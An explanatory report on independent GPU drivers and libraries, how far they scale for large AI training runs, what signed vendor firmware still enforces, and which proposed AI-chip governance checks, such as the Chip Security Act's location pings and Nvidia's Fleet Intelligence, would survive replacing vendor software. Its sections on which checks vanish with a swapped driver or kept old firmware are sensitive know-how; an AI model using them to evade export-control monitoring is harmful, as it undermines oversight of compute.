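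Even a well-equipped machine is slow by data-centre standards. Tinygrad's developers measured 28 GB/s between two Radeon cards. At that speed, the 28 GB of traffic would take one second, 16 times as long as on H100s.

AM's single copy queue would also limit it on AMD's accelerators. One queue is enough for a Radeon card with one PCI Express connection, but on an MI300X it would probably use only one of the seven links at a time.

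### The largest independent configuration

nvdriver holds the record of eight GPUs, from tests on a server with eight V100s. These were the SXM2 version, which connects directly to its neighbours through NVLink, so nvdriver didn't have to handle NVSwitches. The tests are therefore little evidence that it could run an H100 server.

Tiny Corp also sells machines with several GPUs. The original tinybox had six, and Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator tinybox pro goes up for preorder for $40,000* describes one with eight RTX 4090s. According to tinygrad's *tinybox*, the machines ran tinygrad in the MLPerf Training 4.0 benchmark. This shows that tinygrad can train on several GPUs without NCCL or RCCL, but it doesn't clearly show that it can do so with an independent driver, because tinygrad can also use the vendors' drivers.

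Tiny Corp is planning a far larger system, the exabox, which would connect 720 AMD GPUs at 400 gigabits per second and behave like one large GPU. daily.dev's *Tiny Corp Begins Accepting Pre-Orders For Their $10M Exabox* puts the first deliveries in the second or third quarter of 2027. Until then, there is no public test of an independent driver across several servers. With vendor software, CoreWeave trained a model on 8,192 Nvidia GPUs and Oracle trained one on 512 AMD GPUs, according to their statements in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

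### New communication libraries

Several open projects from 2025 and 2026 improve on NCCL or do without part of it, but they mostly replace its algorithms and keep the vendor's driver.

Sul and colleagues added communication between GPUs to ThunderKittens. Their all-reduce takes fewer than 100 lines of code and is faster than NCCL's on eight B200s, partly because it avoids NCCL's intermediate buffers. Across the operations they tested, their code was up to 2.6 times as fast. The largest gains came when the data was scattered through memory, because NCCL has to rearrange such data before sending it.

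They also measured how much of the B200's 900 GB/s NVLink bandwidth a program can use. The GPU's copy engine reached 726 GB/s, a hardware unit for moving blocks of data reached 669 GB/s, and ordinary loads and stores reached only 541 GB/s. The block-moving unit came close to its full speed using only 8 to 16 of the GPU's 148 streaming multiprocessors, so the rest could keep calculating. All this code still calls libcuda to map memory and create multicast objects, and it works only within one NVLink network.

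Modular has written its own all-reduce in its Mojo language. According to Modular's *allreduce*, the code uses peer-to-peer transfers where the hardware allows them and a slower method elsewhere. Modular therefore doesn't need NCCL for this operation, but its software still needs the GPU maker's driver.

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a way to use GPUs from both makers in one training job, which neither vendor's library can do alone. Nvidia's library first combines the data from the Nvidia GPUs, and AMD's library does the same for the AMD GPUs. New code then passes the results between the two groups. The CPU controls the transfer, but the data goes directly from one GPU's memory to the other's through the network cards. Developers who use this method depend on two vendors' drivers instead of one.

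## Could an independent stack carry a large training run?

No independent driver has publicly been used for a training run across more than one server, so nobody knows how well one would manage thousands of GPUs. The best evidence is a June 2026 benchmark entry in which Tiny Corp used its own driver to train an 8-billion-parameter model on one AMD server. Training a 405-billion-parameter model from scratch would take over a million times as much GPU time.

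### tinygrad's benchmark results

MLPerf Training measures how long a machine takes to train a given model to a target quality. Tiny Corp entered four of the five rounds between June 2024 and June 2026.

Tiny Corp's first MLPerf Training entry, in round 4.0, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on two tinyboxes, one with six Nvidia RTX 4090s and the other with six AMD RX 7900 XTXs. In its statement in AIwire's *MLPerf Training 4.0* (2024), Tiny Corp said it was the first to enter the benchmark with AMD accelerators. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MLPerf Training V4.0 is Out and Very Boring* found that the Nvidia machine was about 37 per cent faster than the AMD one. Both machines ran tinygrad, so this compares the cards and doesn't show how tinygrad would perform against Nvidia's or AMD's own software.

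Tiny Corp entered MLPerf Training rounds 4.1 (AIwire, 2024) and 5.0 (MLCommons, 2025), but not round 5.1 in November 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 2025).

For its round 6.0 entry, Tiny Corp trained Llama 3.1 8B on one server with AMD's MI350 accelerators, using 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Tiny Corp told MLCommons that tinygrad's Python driver ran in user space and was faster than the kernel driver because it had less overhead and more control over the hardware. Unlike the ResNet entry, this one is good evidence that tinygrad can train on several GPUs with an independent driver. A standard MI350 server has eight GPUs, the same number as in nvdriver's largest test.

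Tiny Corp's statement includes neither the training time nor the size of the speedup. The closest vendor entry is AMD's, at 109 minutes on eight MI350Xs. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*, gives these times for the same model on other machines with eight GPUs:

| GPU | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 63.5 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 82.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 86.8 |
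| AMD MI350X | 109.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 238.1 |

### The contract for Llama 405B

In 2025 Tiny Corp negotiated a $2 million contract with AMD to get Llama 3.1 405B training on MI350X machines in MLPerf. AMD at first wanted the work to be confidential but relented, and Tiny Corp did it in public.

The contract had not led to a 405B entry by June 2026. Mujtaba's list shows that every round 6.0 result for that model came from Nvidia hardware. Tiny Corp entered the 8B model instead. This isn't clear evidence against independent drivers, because AMD didn't enter the 405B benchmark with its own software either.

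Memory is one obstacle. The usual training method stores a precise copy of each weight and two running averages, at four bytes each. For 405 billion weights that comes to

405 billion × 12 bytes ≈ 4.9 TB,

before counting gradients and intermediate results. Eight MI350Xs have 2.3 TB in total. Developers can use fewer bytes per weight or move some of the data to the CPU's memory, but otherwise they need several servers. In round 5.0 the benchmark required at least 256 GPUs, according to MLCommons, which would be 32 such servers. By round 6.0 HPE had run it on a single rack of GB300s.

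Even a successful entry would have done far less than train the model in full. XPU.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* (2025) explains that the 405B benchmark starts from one saved copy of the model and stops at a later one. According to *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), the 8B benchmark starts from random weights but uses only part of a public collection of web text.

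The fastest 405B entry in round 6.0 took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, as NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports. That is about 965 GPU-hours.

### The size of a full run

Meta trained the original Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

A GPU that sustains 400 TFLOPS would need 9.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 26 million hours. AMD's 8B entry used only 14.5 GPU-hours.

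The next table divides the 26 million hours among the largest numbers of GPUs that each kind of software has used in public tests.

| Software | Most GPUs in a public test | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers | 8 | 375 years |
| AMD's, in MLPerf | 512 | 5.9 years |
| Nvidia's, in MLPerf | 11,616 | 94 days |

Newer chips would shorten these times, but eight GPUs running at 1,200 TFLOPS each would still need 125 years.

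The times also hold only if twice as many GPUs do twice as much work. In round 6.0 the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave called this near-linear. Some of the shortfall may come from the training method, since larger clusters usually process more text between updates and may need more text overall. An independent stack would have the same problem and would lack Nvidia's years of tuning for large clusters.

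### What thousands of GPUs need besides speed

| Need | What it involves | What independent projects have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fault recovery | Replacing a failed GPU or server and restarting the job | Resetting single cards; nothing across servers |
| Monitoring | Tracking temperatures, memory errors and slow GPUs | Timing of individual GPU kernels; nothing for a whole cluster |
| Checkpoints | Saving the model and its training state regularly | tinygrad can save a model; no public test at this scale |
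| New chips | Working drivers and fast kernels soon after launch | Some chips, usually months after the vendor |
| Staff | People who can find a fault at any hour | Small teams; no support for a large cluster |

AMD supplies many of the tools a large training run needs with its GPUs. It says Primus-SaFE manages a cluster, monitors its servers and helps jobs survive failures. According to AMD (2026), its training framework, Primus, also checks a cluster before a run begins and keeps separate logs for each process. A developer could probably use some of these tools with an independent driver, but would have to replace any part that gets its information from AMD's driver.

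Fault recovery matters most, because a fault that is rare on one GPU is common in a cluster. If a driver hung each GPU once a year on average, the owner of an eight-GPU machine would see a hang every six or seven weeks and might consider the driver reliable. On 16,384 GPUs, enough to finish the full run in 67 days without interruptions, the same driver would cause a hang every 32 minutes.

In the simplest form of training, one hang stops the whole job, because the other GPUs wait for the missing gradients. If a driver hangs once per GPU per year, a job on about 16,000 GPUs runs for an average of about 32 minutes before a hang. If the job saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes, it loses about 10 minutes of work each time. If restarting takes another 10 minutes, the cluster does only about 22 minutes of useful work in every 42, and the run takes nearly twice as long. With a driver that hangs once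 per GPU every five years, the job would lose only about 12 per cent of its time. Neither a two-hour benchmark nor a week of tests on eight GPUs can reliably distinguish these two drivers.

Wrong numbers are worse than hangs because the job continues. When the GPUs add up their gradients, an error on one GPU reaches every copy of the model. nvdriver's invalid results on an overclocked V100 are a small example of wrong numbers. An operator can look for such errors by repeating some calculations on a different GPU, but this takes time away from training.

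Checkpoints should be the easiest requirement to meet. The driver only has to copy data to the CPU's memory, and ordinary software can then write it to disk. But saving 4.9 TB quickly needs fast storage and many servers writing at once.

An independent developer takes longer than the vendor to support a new chip. AMD entered MI350X results in round 5.1, seven months before Tiny Corp's MI350 entry. That delay is respectable for a small company, but an AI developer with a new cluster would lose seven months of use while its GPUs lost value.

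Large runs also need staff, even when the vendor's software works. For round 6.0, the benchmarking company KRAI moved Nvidia's training code to Isambard-AI, a British research computer, and ran it on at most 64 GPUs. The computer didn't support two of the plugins the code used, so KRAI had to rework the code before tuning.

### Does AI make independence worthwhile?

One view is that replacing the vendor's software makes no economic sense while that software is available. The vendor's basic software comes with the GPUs at little or no extra cost. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the full run costs about $53 million, so an independent stack that used 10 per cent more GPU time would add over $5 million. The developer would also have to pay people to maintain the stack.

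Independent software could be worth the effort if it were faster, as Tiny Corp reports its driver is. But a developer can often reduce overhead without replacing the driver. AMD recorded each training step of an image model as a single graph and replayed it, which avoided launching every GPU kernel separately from the CPU. This made training 5.3 per cent faster with AMD's usual software. The speedup is likely to be smaller for a large language model, whose GPU kernels run for longer.

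Others argue that independent drivers now take so little work to write with AI agents that the old estimates no longer hold. Three projects from autumn 2026 support this view. One engineer took CUDA++ from its first GPU kernel to a working language model in 25 days, two developers wrote an M4 graphics driver in about a month, and a small group released nvdriver.

These projects are strong evidence of what a first working version costs, but cheaper labour solves only part of the problem. Suppose a team of 20 engineers costs $10 million a year, and AI agents let four people do the same work for $2 million. The $8 million saved is about 15 per cent of the cost of the run, so a stack that wasted about 15 per cent of the run's GPU time would cancel out the saving.

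Agents are also best at problems they can test quickly. They can compile a GPU kernel, run it and compare the result with a known answer hundreds of times a day. A fault that occurs once per GPU-year is much harder to study. To see it ten times, a developer needs ten GPU-years, which takes 15 months on eight GPUs but less than four days on 1,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $175,000 either way, a small sum compared with $53 million.

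The main obstacle is access to a large cluster, while the cost of programmers matters less and less. Companies with such clusters could afford to test an independent stack at that scale, but they have little reason to because they already have the vendor's software. The independent developers who want to replace that software mostly work on a few cards. They would have to borrow or rent a cluster to find faults that appear only at full scale, such as congestion between thousands of servers.

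### If the vendor refuses to supply its software

An organisation that can't get Nvidia's software would probably do better with another maker's chips and that maker's complete stack. AMD is the most obvious choice. In round 6.0, eight MI355Xs came within 6 per cent of eight Nvidia B200s on Llama 3.1 8B and within 5 per cent on a fine-tuning test with a 70-billion-parameter model. Ten other organisations entered results on AMD hardware, and theirs were within 6 per cent of AMD's own on these two tests. There is no comparable evidence that different users can reproduce an independent driver's results.

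AMD's stack is less proven on large clusters. AMD first entered results from more than one server in round 6.0. In the largest run on AMD hardware, Oracle trained the image model FLUX.1 on 512 MI300Xs in 74.4 minutes. Training the same model with Nvidia's software took 17.1 minutes on 512 GB300s and 66 minutes on 32. This comparison overstates AMD's disadvantage because the MI300X dates from 2023, but it shows how many more GPUs a buyer of older chips may need. Chen and colleagues judged in 2025 that even the MI355X could not compete with Nvidia's 72-GPU racks in training the largest models, but they expected the MI400 series to make AMD competitive.

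Google has more experience at scale. In 2024 it ran a benchmark based on GPT-3 on 6,144 of its TPU chips with its own compiler and framework, and reported almost no loss of efficiency compared with 512 chips. But at the time Google offered TPUs only through its cloud, so a customer would depend on Google for both the hardware and the software.

If the US government ordered the refusal, AMD and Google might have to refuse as well. The organisation could then turn to a Chinese maker such as Huawei, which supplies both chips and software. In 2025, George Hotz ranked Nvidia and Google first for training and AMD second, and left third place empty. He said that Huawei's example programs had crashed.

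The comparison changes if the organisation already owns the GPUs. At an assumed $30,000 each, 16,384 of them cost almost $500 million, far more than an independent stack would cost to write. The organisation would probably prefer to keep using its existing copies of the vendor's software. These would keep working on the same GPUs, but would get no fixes or support for newer chips.

An independent stack would become attractive once those old copies no longer met its needs. Even at 60 per cent of the vendor's speed, the stack could finish the full Llama 405B run on the 16,384 GPUs in about 112 days, as long as it kept them running.

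## What does vendor firmware still enforce under an independent driver?

If the owner of a GPU cluster replaced all the vendor's drivers and libraries, every GPU would still start with the vendor's signed firmware. That firmware sets up clocks and power, protects part of the GPU's memory and, on some chips, enforces limits that no driver can change. Replacing the drivers and libraries would remove any limits that exist only in them. There is no public evidence that the firmware on current AI chips checks what a computation is for.

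### How a chip checks a signature

Firmware signing uses a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret, and the chip holds the public key or some means of recognising it. The maker calculates a hash of the firmware, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. When the GPU starts, the chip recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

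Nvidia uses a method called RSA, which works with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the maker calculates

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33.

The signature is 16. The chip then calculates

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4.

This matches the hash, so the chip runs the firmware. If someone alters the firmware and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the chip rejects the file. The right signature for 5 is 14, but calculating it takes the private key.

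Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Nvidia's real keys use a 3,072-bit number, about 925 decimal digits long, and nobody has publicly factored a key of that size.

### Nvidia's start-up chain

The small processors in Nvidia's GPUs run code at different levels of trust, according to the Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. "Heavy-secure" code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature. "Light-secure" code has fewer rights, and heavy-secure code normally has to check and load it. The driver, which runs on the CPU, can't load light-secure code directly.

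Nova's public code and documentation show how this works on an Ampere GPU such as the RTX 3090:

1. After a reset, the GPU runs firmware from a memory chip on the card. A heavy-secure program called FWSEC checks and starts the firmware of other small processors. One of them runs a script that sets memory timings, clocks, the power-up sequence and thermal management, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* explains. Most of the GPU is unusable until this script finishes.
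2. Nova waits for a signal that this stage is complete. It then runs FWSEC again to reserve a write-protected region of GPU memory. FWSEC checks critical parts of the card's stored firmware for tampering and copies them there, according to comments in the Linux kernel source.
3. Nova confirms that the region exists at the expected address. If it finds a region left over from an earlier start, it stops and asks for a GPU reset, as the start-up code by Courbot shows.
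4. Nova loads a heavy-secure program called Booter onto a second processor. The Boot ROM, which is code that Nvidia built permanently into the chip, checks Booter's signature.
5. Booter checks the GSP firmware, places it in protected memory and starts it in light-secure mode.
6. The GSP sends Nova a list of remaining operations, such as register writes and delays. Nova carries them out, and the GSP finishes starting. Fernandes's *Complete GSP boot and begin RPC communication* (2025) added this step.

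A different driver could prepare for these steps differently, but it couldn't do FWSEC's work itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* notes that only heavy-secure code can access the protected region once it exists, and that neither the CPU nor light-secure code can set it up.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs replace steps 2 to 5 with a single message to a security processor, and tinygrad's drivers must send it too. The message includes a hash, a signature and the public key for checking the signature. Since the driver supplies the key, the chip must have some fixed way to recognise Nvidia's, probably a stored fingerprint, or anyone could sign firmware with their own key. The security processor starts from its own ROM as soon as the GPU has power, so it is running before any driver loads.

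### AMD's security processor

On recent AMD cards, amdgpu passes firmware to the Platform Security Processor in a fixed order, according to the driver code by Huang (2016) and later contributors. It first sends a database of keys, then the security processor's own operating system and the power-management firmware. Next, it sets up a protected memory region and loads the firmware for the other blocks. Finally, it loads trusted programs for jobs such as managing the links between GPUs and protecting video from copying.

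The driver copies each firmware file into a buffer and sends the security processor a command to load it. The reply contains the firmware's new address in the protected region. tinygrad's AM driver bypasses the MES scheduler, but it has to load firmware through the security processor like any other driver.

AMD says secure boot on its MI350 accelerators helps ensure that only trusted firmware runs. The accelerators also support attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of its identity. A customer can use attestation to check that a GPU is genuine, but not to learn the purpose of the program running on it.

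### Where each restriction acts

Whether a restriction survives under an independent driver depends on which layer enforces it:

| Layer | Example | After someone replaces the software above the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Library or compiler | Nvidia's CUDA 13 compiler can't target GPUs older than Turing | Disappears; Mesa's NAK compiler supports older ones |
| Kernel driver | Nvidia blocks direct transfers between GeForce cards | Disappears if nothing lower down also blocks them |
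| Firmware setting | Error correction, NVLink and virtual-GPU modes | Remains, but a driver can ask the firmware to change some settings |
| Firmware rule | AMD's signed power tables; protected memory | Remains |
| Fused silicon | Processing units that the maker has turned off | Remains |

Firmware settings are the least clear-cut case of enforcement. On Hopper and Blackwell, the security processor manages settings that the Linux kernel documentation calls "knobs". Each has one value for the current session and another that the card stores and applies at the next start, so a stored setting survives a change of driver. The interface allows both queries and changes, but Nova uses it only to check whether the card should run in virtual-GPU mode.

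Clock and power limits can come from the driver or from the layers beneath it, depending on the card. nvdriver raised the memory clock of Nvidia's V100 by 26 per cent, so Nvidia's driver had set the lower speed, and neither the firmware nor the hardware enforced it. But Nouveau can't raise the clocks of some older Nvidia cards because it lacks signed power-management firmware.

AMD has moved one such limit from the driver to the firmware. The amdgpu driver normally copies a card's power table, which contains clock, voltage and power settings, to the System Management Unit (SMU), the processor that controls power. Quan's patch *enable SCPM support for SMU* (2022) adds support for a protected mode in which AMD signs the table and the security processor delivers it. In this mode, the SMU rejects some of the driver's messages, including one that turns off all its power-management features. An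 independent driver would face the same limits on a card that uses this mode.

A vendor that wanted to prevent independent drivers from bypassing a restriction could move it into firmware. Nvidia has moved much of its kernel driver's work into the GSP firmware, though not necessarily to enforce restrictions.

Disabled units are even harder for an independent driver to use. The full design of Nvidia's Hopper chip has 144 streaming multiprocessors, but the H100 for large servers has only 132 working ones, whether it runs Nvidia's driver or an independent one. Turning off the other 12 lets Nvidia sell chips with small manufacturing defects. GPU makers usually do this with fuses, tiny links in the chip that cannot be restored once burned.

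Some protections need both the firmware and the kernel driver. On newer AMD cards, a program can submit work without calling the kernel driver, but the driver still needs a trustworthy signal that the work is finished. The program therefore puts a special packet in its queue. When the packet runs, it writes an increasing number to memory that the program can read but not change. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel driver sets up this privileged memory. If an independent driver set the wrong permissions on it, a program could fake the signal even with genuine firmware.

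### What the firmware can observe

Firmware needs a lot of information to manage a GPU, but little of it reveals why someone is running a program:

| Subject | Information available to the firmware | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | On AMD, each queue's priority and how far its work has progressed | Who needs the result, and for what |
| Launches | On AMD, the location of the code and the number of threads | Whether a multiplication belongs to training, a chatbot or a physics simulation |
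| Memory | The location of protected regions; trusted code can read much more | What the numbers in a matrix represent |
| Clocks and power | Current speeds, voltages and temperatures | Which of many demanding programs is running |
| Faults | Queues that hang and hardware errors | Whether the user made a mistake or did something forbidden |

AMD's command processors run firmware that reads every packet in a queue. Nvidia's GSP doesn't need to handle each launch, because separate hardware fetches the commands. The GSP does communicate with the kernel driver. During start-up, the Nova driver sends it details of the computer and some configuration settings, and the GSP returns information about the GPU.

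The launch record for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices could be identical in a training run and a weather forecast. Firmware might be able to tell the two apart from a longer pattern, such as the summing of gradients across many GPUs after every step of data-parallel training. But no public documentation describes firmware that looks for such patterns.

There is no public evidence that firmware checks whether a user is complying with a licence. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to forbid most use in data centres, but nothing published suggests that a GeForce card checks whether it is in one.

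In 2021 Nvidia designed the driver for the GeForce RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip would stop people from removing the limit, but a month later it accidentally released a test driver that removed it on some machines. The episode shows that a vendor can target a well-known, repetitive algorithm. Recognising the purpose of an AI program would be much harder, because the same matrix multiplications serve many purposes.

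The lack of evidence about current firmware isn't proof that it makes no such checks, because outsiders can't read its source code.

### Firmware versions and new chips

An independent driver has to exchange data with the firmware in exactly the right format, and the vendor can change that format in any release. In late August 2025 Nova's code still loaded GSP firmware from version 535.113.01. By the end of September, Popple's *Boot GSP to RISC-V active* (2025) was adding support for version 570.144. Of the 2,006 lines in Popple's patches, 577 defined data structures for that one version.

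Popple also added a couple of hundred lines to hide these structures from the rest of the driver, so that developers would have less code to change when supporting another version. They still have to find out what Nvidia has changed.

Independent drivers depend more on the vendor when a new chip comes out, because the chip needs firmware that the vendor has signed for it. The start-up sequence may change too, as it did with Hopper. If Nvidia withheld the signed files for a new GPU, an independent driver could not start it, however well its developers understood the hardware. Independent projects can load these files because Nvidia and AMD currently distribute them for use with Linux.

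An owner can also keep an old version of the GSP firmware, which is an ordinary file that the driver loads each time the GPU starts. If Nvidia added a new restriction to a later version, a machine with the old file and a compatible driver would not get it. Some firmware is stored on the card instead, but it doesn't change automatically either. On AMD cards that support firmware updates from Linux, an administrator has to start the update, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

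Someone who refused every firmware update to avoid a new rule would also miss security fixes. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025), for example, described flaws that could let an attacker with privileged access delete files or crash management software on MI300X servers. Owners had to install a new bundle of GPU firmware to fix them.

Vendors can limit the use of old firmware by storing a minimum version in the chip's fuses. The CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes such a system for an open security design. The system stops an attacker from installing an older version that has a valid signature but known faults. NVIDIA documents a similar check for its Tegra vehicle chips.

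Nova's code shows that some Nvidia GPUs have version fuses too. Booter can come with several signatures, and Courbot's patch *process Booter and patch its signature* (2025) picks one by subtracting the chip's fuse version from the firmware's. Suppose the firmware's version is 3 and it has three signatures:

| Chip's fuse version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Nova skips two signatures and uses the third |
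| 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Nova skips one and uses the second |
| 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | Nova uses the first |
| 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Nova reports an error and doesn't load the firmware |

The last chip needs newer firmware. Skipping Nova's check would presumably achieve nothing, because the Boot ROM makes its own check of the signature.

Nova only reads the fuse version, and Nvidia has not explained publicly when it raises the version on its data-centre GPUs. If an update raised it, the owner might be unable to go back to older firmware. But an owner who never installed the update could keep using the old firmware. A vendor has more control over chips it hasn't sold yet, because it can set a higher minimum version at the factory.

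## Which rules on AI chips would depend on replaceable software?

A rule depends on replaceable software if only the vendor's drivers, libraries or monitoring programs carry it out. Nvidia's location tracking depends on such software, but on-site inspections do not. The US Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed by 5 December 2026, would allow either method.

A governance check is a test or report, built into hardware or software, that helps enforce a rule on where or how people use a chip. Proposed checks include location verification, reports on what a chip has been doing, and licences that expire. A check can send information to someone who decides what to do, or it can slow or stop the chip.

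### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act aims to stop people smuggling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the House bill, introduced in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads a matching Senate bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

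By November it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The same day Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

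Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Act as an addition to the House defence bill in June. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that officials could verify whether anyone had diverted them. The text accepts several methods:

- regular audits at the customer's site
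- regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- location "pings" through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce finds reliable

Audits and company statements don't need any software on the GPU. A ping needs code there, and the text lets the Commerce Department choose whether that code is software or firmware. That choice largely determines whether the ping would still work after someone replaces the driver.

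The Act relies on reporting. Commerce could require companies to notify its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), when a check cannot rule out that a chip has been diverted. The Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes, or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), but it doesn't explicitly forbid such requirements either.

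The Act would not apply to chips in the United States or to products neither designed nor marketed for data centres. It would therefore exclude most of the Radeon and GeForce cards that tinygrad supports, but it targets products like AMD's Instinct accelerators and Nvidia's H100.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March version for calling for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, and for giving Commerce too long to act. Rehman acknowledges having no legal experience, but the objection to predictable inspections is sound, and the June version has the same wording on inspections. The June version also weakens the duty to verify, which applied "to the maximum extent practicable" in March but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations to Congress in June.

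Stronger checks could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to study improvements and up to two more to require them.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, enough for about six clusters of 16,384 GPUs each. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

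The software is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia can therefore enforce the rule commercially, because a provider that doesn't take part can lose its partner status.

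Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and reports on their GPUs. Nvidia presented it in 2025 as optional software that could read information about a GPU but not change its settings. It estimates a GPU's location from data about the server and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and gets the reply 4 milliseconds later, the machine that replied can be at most

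200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away.

Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a machine is nearby, but a slow one is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because a busy network also causes delays.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, Voltgrid News reports. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. It is also too coarse to confirm that a GPU is still in the building where its owner is supposed to keep it.

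A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in China could rent GPUs in Singapore over the internet, and Mollman reports that this worries US lawmakers too. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. A cloud company has to follow these rules whichever driver it uses.

### Usage reports and licences that expire

A usage report could simply give the number of hours each GPU was busy, but it would need more detail to help enforce rules on training large models. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that firmware occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in the GPU's memory. Inspectors could later compare these fingerprints with the developer's account of its training runs. No public documentation shows that current firmware does this.

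A licence that expires allows a chip to do a limited amount of work. The chip then slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, described this scheme in 2024. They called it "offline licensing" because the chip would not need a constant connection to the regulator. Nvidia already uses temporary licences commercially. A virtual machine that shares a GPU through Nvidia's software borrows a licence for a limited time, and its performance drops if it can't get one.

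Refusing service, unlike reporting, doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem and acting on it. But its mistakes cost more. If a fault in the licensing system stopped 16,384 GPUs for a day, the lost time would be worth almost $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, whereas a fault in a reporting system would leave them running.

### Which checks would survive a change of software?

For each check, the table shows whether the rule still holds if the owner runs none of the vendor's software above the firmware.

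| Check | Where it runs | Reports or refuses | Does the rule still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | At the data centre | Reports | Yes |
| Company's statement | In the company's records | Reports | Yes |
| Fleet Intelligence | On the customer's servers | Reports | Only if someone follows up missing reports |
| Ping signed with a hardware key | On the chip; other software carries the messages | Reports | Largely, but other software must deliver the answer |
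| Usage report from a driver | In the driver | Reports | Only if someone follows up missing reports |
| Usage log in firmware | On the chip | Reports | Largely, but inspectors must be able to collect the log |
| Licence that a driver checks | In the driver | Refuses | No |
| Licence that firmware checks | On the chip | Refuses | Yes, if the chip can't compute without that firmware |

A licence check in the driver is the weakest design by this test, because replacing the driver removes the check and outsiders may not notice. If the driver had to send reports to a regulator, replacing it would at least leave a gap in the regulator's records. For now, even checks in the driver would cover almost every large cluster, because no one has publicly shown an independent driver running a training job on more than one server.

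### What a regulator can learn from a missing report

A missing report is evidence only if the regulator expected one. The Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, so officials would know which chips had stopped reporting.

Suppose 100,000 GPUs have to report every day. On one day 1,000 of them miss a report because of network faults or maintenance, and another 100 because someone has smuggled them abroad. The chance that a silent GPU is a smuggled one is then

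100 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 9 per cent.

If officials wait two weeks, and by then the operators have fixed all but 20 of the innocent cases, the chance rises to

100 / (20 + 100) ≈ 83 per cent.

This is a good reason for the June text to allow companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they have to notify BIS.

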